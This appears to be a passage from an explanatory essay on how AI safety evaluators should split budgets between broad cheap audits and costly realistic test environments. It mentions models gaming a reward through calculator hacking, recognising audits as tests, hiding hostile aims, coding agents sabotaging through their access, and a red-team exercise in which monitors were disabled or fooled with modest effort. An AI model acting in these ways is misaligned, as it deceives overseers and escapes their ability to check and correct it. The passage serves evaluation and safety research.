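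### Broad coverage or a few severe routes

The allocation rule can only divide money among threats that somebody has listed. Broad, cheap testing is the main protection against unlisted threats. For instance, OpenAI's audit of replayed conversations could find calculator hacking because nobody had to describe the behaviour beforehand.

Breadth is especially attractive to independent evaluators with little money. At the audit prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $5,000 buys about 5,400 ordinary audits or 260 refined ones. Suppose an unknown failure can occur in one scenario in 1,000, and an ordinary audit of such a scenario reveals it 20% of the time, while a refined audit reveals it 80% of the time. If every audit uses a different scenario, the ordinary audits have a 66% chance of revealing the failure and the refined ones have a 19% chance.

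An outsider's work is also more useful if it doesn't repeat the developer's. Cotra would like outside investigators to think of many hypotheses about risk and find creative ways to test them, which favours building a variety of environments over polishing a single one.

However, a model may recognise all the cheap audits as tests from the same signs, and someone has to read the transcripts that the judge flags. If the judge flagged 2% of the 5,400 audits and each took 15 minutes to read, a reviewer would need 27 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $4,000 and nearly double the bill.

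Concentrating realism makes most sense where a few known routes account for most of the possible harm. Sabotage by internal coding agents fits this better than the other threats do, since most of the routes Anthropic has described depend on a coding agent's access. One convincing coding environment can therefore be used to test several routes, which spreads the cost of building it. The developer's own staff might also face the kind of failure found there.

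This approach depends on someone choosing the right routes in advance. If the list is wrong, the evaluator will study the wrong danger in detail. A few thousand ordinary audits cost less than one good replica, so a developer can afford to reduce this risk. It should pay for the broad search first, then spend most of the remaining money on realistic tests of internal agents. An independent evaluator without access to real traffic or internal tools should usually spend most of its money on broad searches and reserve realistic tests for work that it does itself.

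Spending more on realism may not be enough for the most severe threats. Vojta argues that the situations with the highest stakes are usually the most expensive to stage convincingly, so testing alone cannot settle how a model would behave in them. Vojta is considering a capable model that hides hostile aims, and does not claim that such a model is likely. Vojta also calls the central claim a conjecture, since nobody has a rigorous account of how the cost of a test grows with task complexity.

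A commenter objected that evaluators don't need to build a whole environment in advance, because a simulator could generate each part when the model reaches it and roll the run back if something goes wrong. Vojta replied that this would also be costly in a complex situation, since the evaluator would end up building large parts of the environment in detail. The results of critique refinement are consistent with his reply, because models could still usually pick out the refined audits even though they cost much more.

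Vojta still considers testing worth funding because it catches failures that involve no strategy. But a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) has a gap at the highest stakes if it rests mainly on tests the model has passed. Part of the budget for that threat should therefore go to safeguards that work during real use, such as monitoring and limits on access.

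Safeguards need testing too. METR's progress report for June (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.
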